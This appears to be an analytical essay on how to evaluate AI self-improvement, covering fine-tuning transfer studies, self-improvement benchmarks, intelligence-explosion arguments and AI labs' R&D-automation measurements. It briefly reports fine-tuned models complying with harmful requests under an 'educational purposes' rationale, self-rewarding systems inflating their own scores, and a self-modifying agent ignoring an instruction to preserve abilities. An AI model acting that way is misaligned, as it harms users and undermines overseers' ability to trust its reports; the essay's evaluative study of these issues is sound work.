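Later experiments suggest that the training method matters less than how developers use it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 worked solutions, and after one pass they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting level. By the end, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. An evaluator who tested the model only during the dip would have concluded that the training did not transfer.

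The result also depended on the examples and the model. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, but training on worked attempts at Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the science score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so Ren and colleagues think that habits transferred, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to produce longer answers without reasoning any better.

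The same training made the models comply with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Testing the models only on reasoning problems would not have shown this.

Other work also contradicts a simple ranking of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning outside the training tasks if the data are suitable. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, after training on problems with images, supervised fine-tuning transferred better than reinforcement learning to text-only problems. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than a limit of supervised fine-tuning.

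### Whether the mathematics is what helps

Trials of mental training in people use active control groups. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with the same purpose for AI. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on ordinary chat requests. A *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the chat replies.

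Training a model on mathematics raised its score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, but training it on chat raised the score to 82.3%. Chat training also raised its score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as mathematics training did (79.8%). Most of the gain therefore did not require mathematics training. The gains were real, since the models made fewer reasoning errors as well as fewer formatting errors. Both kinds of training may have brought out abilities that the model already had but seldom used.

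The two copies differed more on other tests. Training on mathematics left the science score unchanged at 43.4%, whereas it had added 15 points in the larger model that Huan and colleagues used. When another model judged open-ended conversations, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9% of its comparisons and the copy trained on chat won 61.2%.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this explanation in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects and tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training came from another subject. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues note that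 the models' original training text contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science, and much less of the other three. Practice in any subject can therefore bring out skills that are already familiar, but a model still has to learn the rest.

If so, programming is a poor held-out test for a model trained on mathematics, because almost any training raises programming scores. Logic puzzles are a better test, because a gain there would be harder to explain as training bringing out an ability the model already had.

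### SelfImprove-Bench

In all these studies, people chose the training. Some newer systems choose their own changes, which makes it harder to know what they have trained on. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems. It counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks the system never met while changing itself, and as *task fitting* to the extent that it is confined to the training instances. This definition of self-improvement is narrower than the ordinary one, which depends on who made the change, not on how widely the gain applies.

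The test uses six games, paired by the skill they mainly require. Farm (growing crops for profit) and Combat (card battles) require planning. Hero (a text adventure with hidden rules) and Sweepmine (a version of Minesweeper) require reasoning. Minecraft (collecting materials) and Astray (finding the way through a maze) require exploration.

Xu and colleagues tried three methods of self-improvement that change an agent's harness after each game but leave the underlying model alone. ACE maintains a playbook of written advice, AHE edits the prompts, tools and code, and HyperAgents uses a program called an improver to edit the agent's code. They paired each method with each of six games, for 18 pairs in total. They then tested the agents at five levels, each further from what the agents had practised.

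| Level | What the agent plays | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A game instance it has played before | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game from a different pair | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

From G1 to G3, the number of improvements falls with distance, as it does in people. Surprisingly, in 8 of the 18 pairs at G0, the agent did worse when it replayed an instance than it had the first time. Later edits to the harness may have undone earlier lessons. But six of the eight drops were smaller than 0.05 on a scale where a good solution usually scores about 1, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of the drops could be luck.

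Some of the gains are too large to be luck. In Combat, AHE's score rose from 0.67 to 1.43 on new instances and from 0.30 to 1.20 on harder ones. AHE had written a program that searches possible battle plans for the one that leaves the player healthiest. HyperAgents wrote a similar program and made similar gains. Like S.F.'s use of running times, this technique applies to one kind of material, but it works just as well when the battles get harder.

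Transfer between two games could depend on which one is practised. All three methods got better at Sweepmine after practising Hero, but slightly worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. Xu and colleagues also report that HyperAgents sometimes did better at a game after practising a different one than after practising the game itself. One of these cases is less surprising because practising Hero had made HyperAgents slightly worse at Hero, so practising almost any other game could have given a better result.

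Rankings changed with difficulty too. HyperAgents beat AHE by 1.18 to 1.08 on new Farm instances at the practised difficulty, but AHE won by 1.07 to 0.94 on harder ones. AHE won there because it had already scored 1.07 before practising, while HyperAgents gained 0.09 and still finished behind. In the maze game, even the ranking by improvement changed. HyperAgents improved most at the practised level but got slightly worse on harder mazes, where AHE improved. Each maze score comes from five fixed mazes, so this reversal is weak evidence.

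Varied practice helped in some games. HyperAgents scored 0.77 on new Combat instances after practising a single instance repeatedly, and 1.43 after practising random ones. On harder instances, it scored 0.51 and 1.31, respectively. In Hero, repeating one instance did not hurt performance at the practised difficulty, but the agent had learned little from either kind of practice.

### When the remaining gap is small

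Xu and colleagues express each gain as the share of the remaining gap that the agent closed:

Share closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

An agent whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, against a reference score of 1, has closed half the gap. This measure is useful for comparing agents with different starting scores, but it becomes unstable as the starting score approaches the reference, because it divides by the difference between the two, which approaches zero.

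On replayed Minecraft tasks, AHE fell from 0.903 to 0.728 and ACE from 0.162 to 0.077. AHE's fall was only about twice as large as ACE's, but its share closed was −179% compared with ACE's −10%, because AHE had started only about 0.1 below the maximum score. On new Farm instances, AHE lost just 0.025 points, but its share closed was −34%. On harder Minecraft tasks, AHE fell from 1.000 to 0.600, the largest fall at any of the first four levels, but its share closed can't be calculated because it had started at the maximum score.

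The percentages also depend on the choice of reference. Calculated from the published figures, the reference for new Farm instances is 1.179, the score HyperAgents itself got after practice. Its 100% therefore means that it did best of the agents tested, not that it reached the maximum possible score. After practising Combat, it scored 1.191 at Farm, or 109%.

Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer has a similar flaw. They divide a model's average percentage gain in other subjects by its average percentage gain in mathematics, so a small gain in mathematics inflates the result. A version of their model that learned from shorter solutions got +742 for other kinds of reasoning, while the one trained by reinforcement learning got +80. The first result was about nine times higher because that version's mathematics scores had risen by only 18% on average, compared with about 176% for the other.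 The ratio also exaggerates losses. The version that learned from shorter solutions got −250 for tasks that need little reasoning, while another version that scored worse on those tasks got −41.

Both measures can mislead when read without the raw scores. An evaluator can also set a minimum gap in advance and report no ratio when the gap is smaller.

### A comparison with a fixed improver

A system that can edit the part of itself that makes the edits may improve because its edits get better or because it makes more of them. Xu and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in a smaller experiment on Combat. They applied HyperAgents' method to another harness, from the company DeepSeek, which initially scored 0.751. The score rose to 1.326 with an improver that could change itself and to 1.207 with one that could not.

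About four-fifths of the gain required no change to the improver. The other fifth, 0.12 points, might be due to a better improver or to chance, since there was only one run of each kind. With other models in place of DeepSeek's, the scores were 1.274 and 0.941, even though those improvers could also change themselves. The best Combat score, 1.433, came from the main experiment, where HyperAgents was allowed to edit its improver but kept no edits to it.

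### RSI-Env

A system that can retrain its own model has more ways to improve or damage itself than one that can edit only its harness. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let agents change both the model and the harness. Each run started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with published weights, in a very simple harness with two tools. Over up to ten three-hour rounds, an agent could write training examples, train the model, edit the harness and test the results.

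A separate controller kept the final tests out of the agent's reach. It accepted any new version that ran properly, even if that version was no better. In the *Self* runs, each accepted version made the next one. In the *Teacher* runs, a fixed outside agent made the changes. This agent was OpenAI's Codex, running either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

In some runs the agent was told to improve in general, and in others to improve reasoning, knowledge, or the use of computer tools. It got no test results during these runs and was not told which tests would come at the end. The table gives the changes for the Self runs, in percentage points. The average is a simple mean of the four.

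| Instruction | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Facts (SimpleQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve in general | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| Improve reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Improve use of tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 | +5.5 |
| Improve knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 | +0.1 |

Qu and colleagues present the knowledge run as a case of sustained improvement. The agent first changed its harness, which raised its score on factual questions from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and the score rose to 88%.

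The agent had also been told to preserve its other abilities, but it did not. The four changes (−12.2, +13.4, −6.8 and +6.0) average 0.1 points. A reader who saw only the factual questions would conclude that the agent had clearly improved, and one who saw only the science questions would conclude the opposite, although both tests draw on knowledge. The average gives science 25% of the weight. If science counted for more than about 26% and the other three tests shared the rest equally, the average would be negative.

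The mathematics test has only 30 questions, so a rise of 13.4 points amounts to four more correct answers. If the final version had answered one fewer question correctly, the average change across the four tests would have been −0.7 points instead of +0.1. The average change on the other three tests was −4.3 points.

None of the four Self runs in the table or the eight Teacher runs with the same instructions was a Pareto improvement, and eight of these 12 runs had a negative average. Yampolskiy described this problem.

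In a further set of runs, the agent knew which test it had to improve on and could ask for its score, but this did not solve the problem. Self did better than before on computer tasks, rising from 12.4% to 18.0%. On factual questions, it fell by more than 16 points, to 65.6%.

Stronger Teachers were not reliably better than Self. In the knowledge runs, for example, the system reached 88.0% on factual questions with Self, 86.6% with Sol, and 82.0% with Astra. But the agents put in different amounts of work. All runs had 30 hours available, and in those without test results, Self used 25 to 29 hours, Astra 4 to 7, and Sol little more than one. Astra, however, made the most tool calls. The results therefore do not show which model improves the system more for a given amount of effort.

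The controller tested every version on each question three times, so each score depends partly on luck in those attempts. If every mathematics question were equally hard, this luck would give the change in the mathematics score a standard error of about 7 points, so the rise of 13.4 points is uncertain. For the science test, which has 198 questions, the standard error is under 3 points, so the fall of 12.2 points is very unlikely to come from this kind of luck.

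Luck in the improvement process is harder to judge. Qu and colleagues report only one run for each combination of instruction and improver. If they had repeated the knowledge run from the beginning, the agent might have written different training examples and ended up better at science and worse at facts. Testing the final version on more questions cannot show how much results vary between runs.

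### Why most systems aim at a checkable target

A system that improves itself needs some way to tell a better version from a worse one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules for solving problems. It depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, so the user did much of the work of judging which changes were improvements.

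Most current systems replace the user with an automatic check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, outside standard, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. Very few systems also change the standard.

A system can run an automatic check thousands of times, and a good check is hard to fool. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest improvements come with the most reliable checks. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work as the least. Systems that reward themselves can learn to raise their own scores without doing the task better. The survey describes a study of literary translation in which models that revised their own drafts mostly improved the fluency and style, and did less to fix places where the translation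 failed to convey the original.

Most reported successes are on tasks with checkable results, which limits what they can establish about other tasks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, examined 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against something a machine can check, such as an answer key. In a wider count of 55 examples of self-improvement, they found that 53 came from fields where people verify success through executable tests, simulations or reproducing a known result. The other two were in robotics and a narrow legal task.

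Differences in what models know don't fully explain the gaps. Models answer exam questions in economics, law and history about as well as in some fields where self-improvement has worked, but practice in these three subjects has no answer key. Models also score much lower on practical work than on exam questions, by 35 to 83 points in the six pairs of tests that Tan and colleagues compared. Five of the six pairs use results from different systems, so the exact differences mean little, but scores were lower on practical work in all six.

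A system that has improved at programming might also have become better at choosing a research question or advising a patient, but published results seldom test this. Tan and colleagues argue for moving into such fields, yet they validated their own system on programming and on science questions with fixed answers. SelfImprove-Bench and the final tests in RSI-Env also use tasks with definite goals or answers, so they measure transfer from one checkable task to another. Gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones. In Yin and colleagues' results, models rewarded only for checkable answers stayed far behind in open-ended conversation, including one trained on 46 times as many prompts.

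### A protocol for testing transfer

An evaluator testing a claimed improvement should save the original version of the system and choose the tests before any training begins. The tests should vary in how closely they resemble the training tasks. For a system trained on algebra, the most similar tests would be new algebra problems of the same difficulty, followed by harder algebra problems, other mathematics, and logic puzzles. The least similar could be a task with no answer key, such as writing advice for a particular reader, graded by human judges who don't know which version wrote each response.

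Rotating the training task also helps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains an agent in one simulated environment, tests it in the others, and then repeats this with a different training environment. Results from a single pair of tasks can be misleading, as they would have been for anyone who tested Hero and Sweepmine in only one direction.

The evaluator should run the original version on the same tests, including tests of abilities that nobody meant to change, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With many tests, some scores will fall slightly by chance, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. Ruling out a small loss takes many questions. If a system scores about 70% both before and after training, on different questions each time, the evaluator needs about 1,800 questions before training and another 1,800 after to be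 95% confident that the true score has not fallen by more than 3 points. Fewer are needed if both versions answer the same questions, though 30 would still be too few.

Both versions need the same model calls, time and tools during the test, or the newer one may score higher just by working longer. Yampolskiy likewise excluded extra memory and faster processors from recursive self-improvement. To control for the training, one copy of the system could spend the same amount of computation on unrelated material, as Yin and colleagues' chat copy in effect did. If the system can edit its own improver, another copy should have an improver that stays fixed.

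Finally, researchers should repeat the whole improvement process several times from the same starting point and report every result, not just the best. Suppose the final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points among both these runs and the control runs. The difference between one run and one control then has a standard error of about 7 points, which would hide most of the changes that Qu and colleagues observed. With eight runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2.5 points.

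## Judging whether a system is getting better at improving itself

A system can improve itself for years without getting better at it. Its improvements compound only if each one makes the next larger or easier to find. Long before any machine could improve itself, people argued about whether such compounding was possible, and evaluators can use those arguments to help decide what to measure.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

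In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The argument doesn't include a figure for how much better each machine is than the one before. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the machine after 50 generations is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the gain instead starts at 10% and halves with each generation, every machine still designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the first.

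The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing step an explicit premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version also works if intelligence is not a single thing. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. This capacity must also correlate with the capacities we care about. For example, skill at AI research might amplify itself and also correlate with skill at medicine. Without the correlation, machines would become much better at building AI researchers but no better at anything else.

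### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

The economist Robin Hanson mocked this kind of argument in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined somebody who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to make himself better, and then uses his new abilities to improve the theory. Few people would expect this to happen, because what makes a person healthier has little to do with what makes him richer or better organised. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, because the word sums up many mental abilities and most improvements are to specific ones.

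S.F.'s digit span and the trials of mental training support Hanson, since people mostly improved at what they practised. But Chalmers's argument could work if AI research is one of the specific abilities that improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish a "narrow" capability, which helps to find better AI algorithms, from a "broad" one, which produces economic value. Only the narrow capability has to feed back into research for progress in algorithms to accelerate by itself. AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving AI, and at other tasks that are easy to check, while improving slowly at medicine or management. That would make Hanson wrong about AI research, though right about intelligence in general.

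His objection also applies within AI research, because training a model involves many processes. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process ends up needing no computing power, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit further gains.

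In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that claims of sustained, accelerating growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. He gives several reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, and by one well-known estimate, it takes over 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling regularly as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step in research can delay all the others. Computers need energy and materials, which are limited. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced much smaller increases in performance.

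One reply is that limits must eventually end an explosion, but it could go a long way first. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that obstacles usually slow growth in finite systems, giving an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows at what point growth from automated AI research will slow. If it slows only after machines have far surpassed people, much of what Good predicted will have happened.

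This reply doesn't answer the point about ideas, because if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, an explosion never starts. Cunningham and colleagues agree that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Unlike wheat, though, AI can do some of the research. AI differs less from semiconductors, since computers have long helped engineers design chips, and chip research still needed many more people. The outcome depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

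### Growth at different strengths of feedback

A simple model expresses this balance as one number, r:

Rate of improvement = k × I^r

*I* is the system's intelligence, and *k* covers everything else that affects progress, such as the number of researchers. The table shows how long intelligence takes to double if *I* starts at 1 and *k* stays at 0.1 a year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
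|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When r is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 5 years, the next ones take 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so the model predicts infinite intelligence after 10 years. No real system could reach that, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

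More intelligence speeds up improvement whenever r is above 0. If r is 0.5, a system that doubles its intelligence improves about 1.4 times as fast as before. An explosion requires r to be above 1, so AI can speed up AI research even when r is far too low for an explosion.

The value of r also depends on the unit of intelligence. AI progress has been roughly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index and roughly exponential on METR's time horizon. If k were constant, the same models would give an r of 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

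Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by modelling *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as training a model to a given level of capability takes less computing power. It has equal units and a true zero. By one measure, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less computing power by 2026, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. They call acceleration *self-sustaining* if the percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises, while people, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the simple model, this happens when r is above 1.

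### Why fast progress does not reveal r

Outside inputs have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the model, this growth raises k.

Suppose r is 0, so AI gives no help with research, but a company triples its research effort every year. If it gains 1 unit of capability in the first year, it gains 3 in the second and 9 in the third. The gains will stop accelerating when research effort stops growing, even though a chart of them looks like the start of an explosion. Steady exponential growth is also ambiguous. If r is 0.5 and k doubles every year, intelligence eventually quadruples every year, and you couldn't tell from a chart of intelligence alone whether this was the cause or r was 1 and k was constant.

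AI may be partly causing the growth in inputs. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. Holding money and computing power fixed removes this feedback, which is appropriate when judging whether AI has become a better researcher. A forecast of how fast AI will progress needs to include it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements amplify themselves. He proposes a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

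R = (share of the benefit that reaches later research × potential benefit) / growth in difficulty

Suppose one more unit of capability could make research 30% more productive, but only two-thirds of this benefit reaches later research because people need time to check and adopt what the AI produces. The actual benefit is then 20%. If each unit also makes further progress 25% harder, R is 20/25, or 0.8. An extra improvement then leads to only 0.8 times as much further improvement in the next round, and its effect dies away. If the company gets better at using the AI's work, so that 90% of the benefit comes through, R rises to 1.08 and small improvements start to compound, even though the AI model is the same.

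In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers makes every round faster but leaves R unchanged. He also shows that companies could together set off an acceleration that none could set off alone. For example, if one extra improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other, the total is 1.1.

### Schmidhuber's success-story criterion

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber devised a rule that a self-modifying system can use to decide which of its changes to keep. The system calculates its average reward per unit of time since it started and since each change it has kept. Under the *success-story criterion*, the average since each change must be higher than the average since the previous change, or since the start for the first change. If the criterion isn't met, the system undoes its most recent changes until it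 is.

Suppose a system changes itself at time 50 and again at time 80. Its total reward is 40 at time 50, 73 at time 80 and 100 at time 100.

| Period | Reward earned | Time taken | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Since the change at time 50 | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Since the change at time 80 | 27 | 20 | 1.35 |

The averages rise, so the system keeps both changes. If the total at time 80 had been 78, the system would have earned only 22 since then, or 1.1 per unit of time. That is below 1.2, so the system would undo the later change and keep the earlier one.

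The measured time includes the time the system spends modifying and testing itself, so a change has to bring enough reward to make up for the time spent finding it. The reward since a change also includes the benefits of later changes. The system can therefore keep a change that only helps it find better changes.

But a system can meet the criterion without becoming better at improving itself. In the example, the system earned a reward of 0.8 per unit of time before the first change, 1.1 between the changes and 1.35 after the second. The rate rose by 0.3 after the first change and by 0.25 after the second, so there is no sign that the improvements are getting larger. The system may still have become better at improving itself if the second change was harder to find. The rewards might also have risen because the tasks got easier or somebody supplied a faster computer.

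An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the earlier and later improvers the same unimproved agent, the same new task and the same number of attempts. Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind on systems that rewrite their own code.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) relies on tests instead. It starts with one programming agent, built around a language model that never changes. In each round, it selects an agent from its archive, has that agent modify a copy of its own code, and tests the copy on programming tasks. It adds the copy to the archive so later rounds can build on it.

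The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, from 20% to 50%. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also went from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming test. These scores show that the agents became better programmers. They may also have become better at improving themselves, because modifying an agent is a programming job, but the scores do not measure this directly. This reasoning does not apply outside programming, since an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at rewriting its own code. The part of the system that decides what to change is also fixed.

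To remove these limits, Zhang and colleagues built HyperAgents, whose improver can rewrite both itself and the part that does the task. HyperAgents raised its score on Polyglot from 8.4% to 26.7%, doing about as well as its predecessor. They then had it learn two very different tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing the reward rules that train a simulated robot. The table gives the median scores on held-out tasks across five runs.

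| Task | Starting agent | Improver fixed | Improver can edit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether papers are accepted | 0 | 0 | 0.710 |
| Writing reward rules for a robot | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that editing the improver helped, and the logs contain examples of how. One improver wrote itself a program to track scores across versions, and another kept notes on what had worked. After one change made an agent accept 94% of papers, the second improver noted that the change had gone too far and proposed stricter rules for the next version.

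Much of the rise in the paper-review score, from zero to 0.710, could have come from learning to answer in the required format. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't use that format, and any agent that did could have got about half the answers right by guessing. Still, the best agents often beat 0.630, the score of an existing human-designed reviewing program.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improvers on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. Graders produced by the original improver had a median score of 0, while those from improvers that had practised on papers and robots reached 0.630. To check that this gain did not simply come from starting with a better grader, they transferred the improver and the agent separately. A practised improver working on the original grader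 reached 0.620, while the original improver working on a practised agent reached only 0.100.

This is good evidence that the improvers had learned something useful beyond their original tasks. But the starting graders also failed because of their answer format, and the practised improvers may have been much better at noticing and fixing that fault without being much better at later improvements. Starting every improver with a grader that already answers in the right format would show whether they are better at those too.

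The evidence for compounding is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds and let the improvers keep changing, improvers with earlier practice reached 0.640 and those without it 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier practice may therefore help an improver start better without making it much better in the end. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying language model, the tasks and the rule for selecting agents all stayed fixed.

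The Huxley–Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, selects agents by how well their descendants perform. The paper reports that the agent with the best score is often not the one whose descendants do best. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its modified copies average 48%, while another scores 40% and its copies average 55%. Selecting by current score favours the first agent, although the second is a better basis for further improvement.

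An agent's benchmark score is poor evidence of how good it is at improving itself. An agent can score well through a specialised trick that leaves its code hard to change, while a lower-scoring agent may have better tools for finding its own faults. The scores of an agent's descendants are better evidence, but they take much longer to collect, and a few lucky descendants can make an ordinary agent look like a good improver.

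### What AI companies measure

AI companies are in the best position to see whether AI is speeding up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures measure Claude's share of the code and the amount engineers add, not how much faster research is going. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a long program can be worse than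 a short one.

Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tests its models directly, by asking each new model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test measures one skill a self-improving system would need, and the task is the same each time. But the goal is fixed and easy to check, and the program is much smaller than the ones that train Claude.

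Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement, as long as the judge does not favour newer models.

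In September 2026, Anthropic combined evidence of this kind in an R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work fully on its own in any of the areas measured.

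Anthropic calculated these shares from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for this, and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the whole process has become. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

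The rising success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks are better evidence about actual research than public benchmark scores. But OpenAI chose the tasks, and success at them does not show how much sooner its next model will be ready. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that its staff find the models useful, but it is weaker evidence of how much the models contribute, since a 100-fold rise could be from 0.1% to 10%.

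### Whether AI has doubled the rate of progress

A more direct approach is to measure how fast models are improving and then estimate how much of any change in that rate AI caused. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress caused by AI. On 5 November, METR published an independent estimate that put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

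According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it called that percentage very uncertain. If the percentage is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's best estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not doubled the rate of progress. But METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so AI may have more than doubled the rate.

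The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR explained that its own figure, 1.9, was higher because it included unreleased models, so the rise is not a sign of further acceleration. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought, and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

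Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

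Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. AI assistance might double the speed of research once, after which progress would continue steadily at the new rate. For acceleration to sustain itself, each new generation of AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

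Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is that strong. Most of them work at universities, though two work at METR. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, so the return is 1. From past models, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if those 7 points make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

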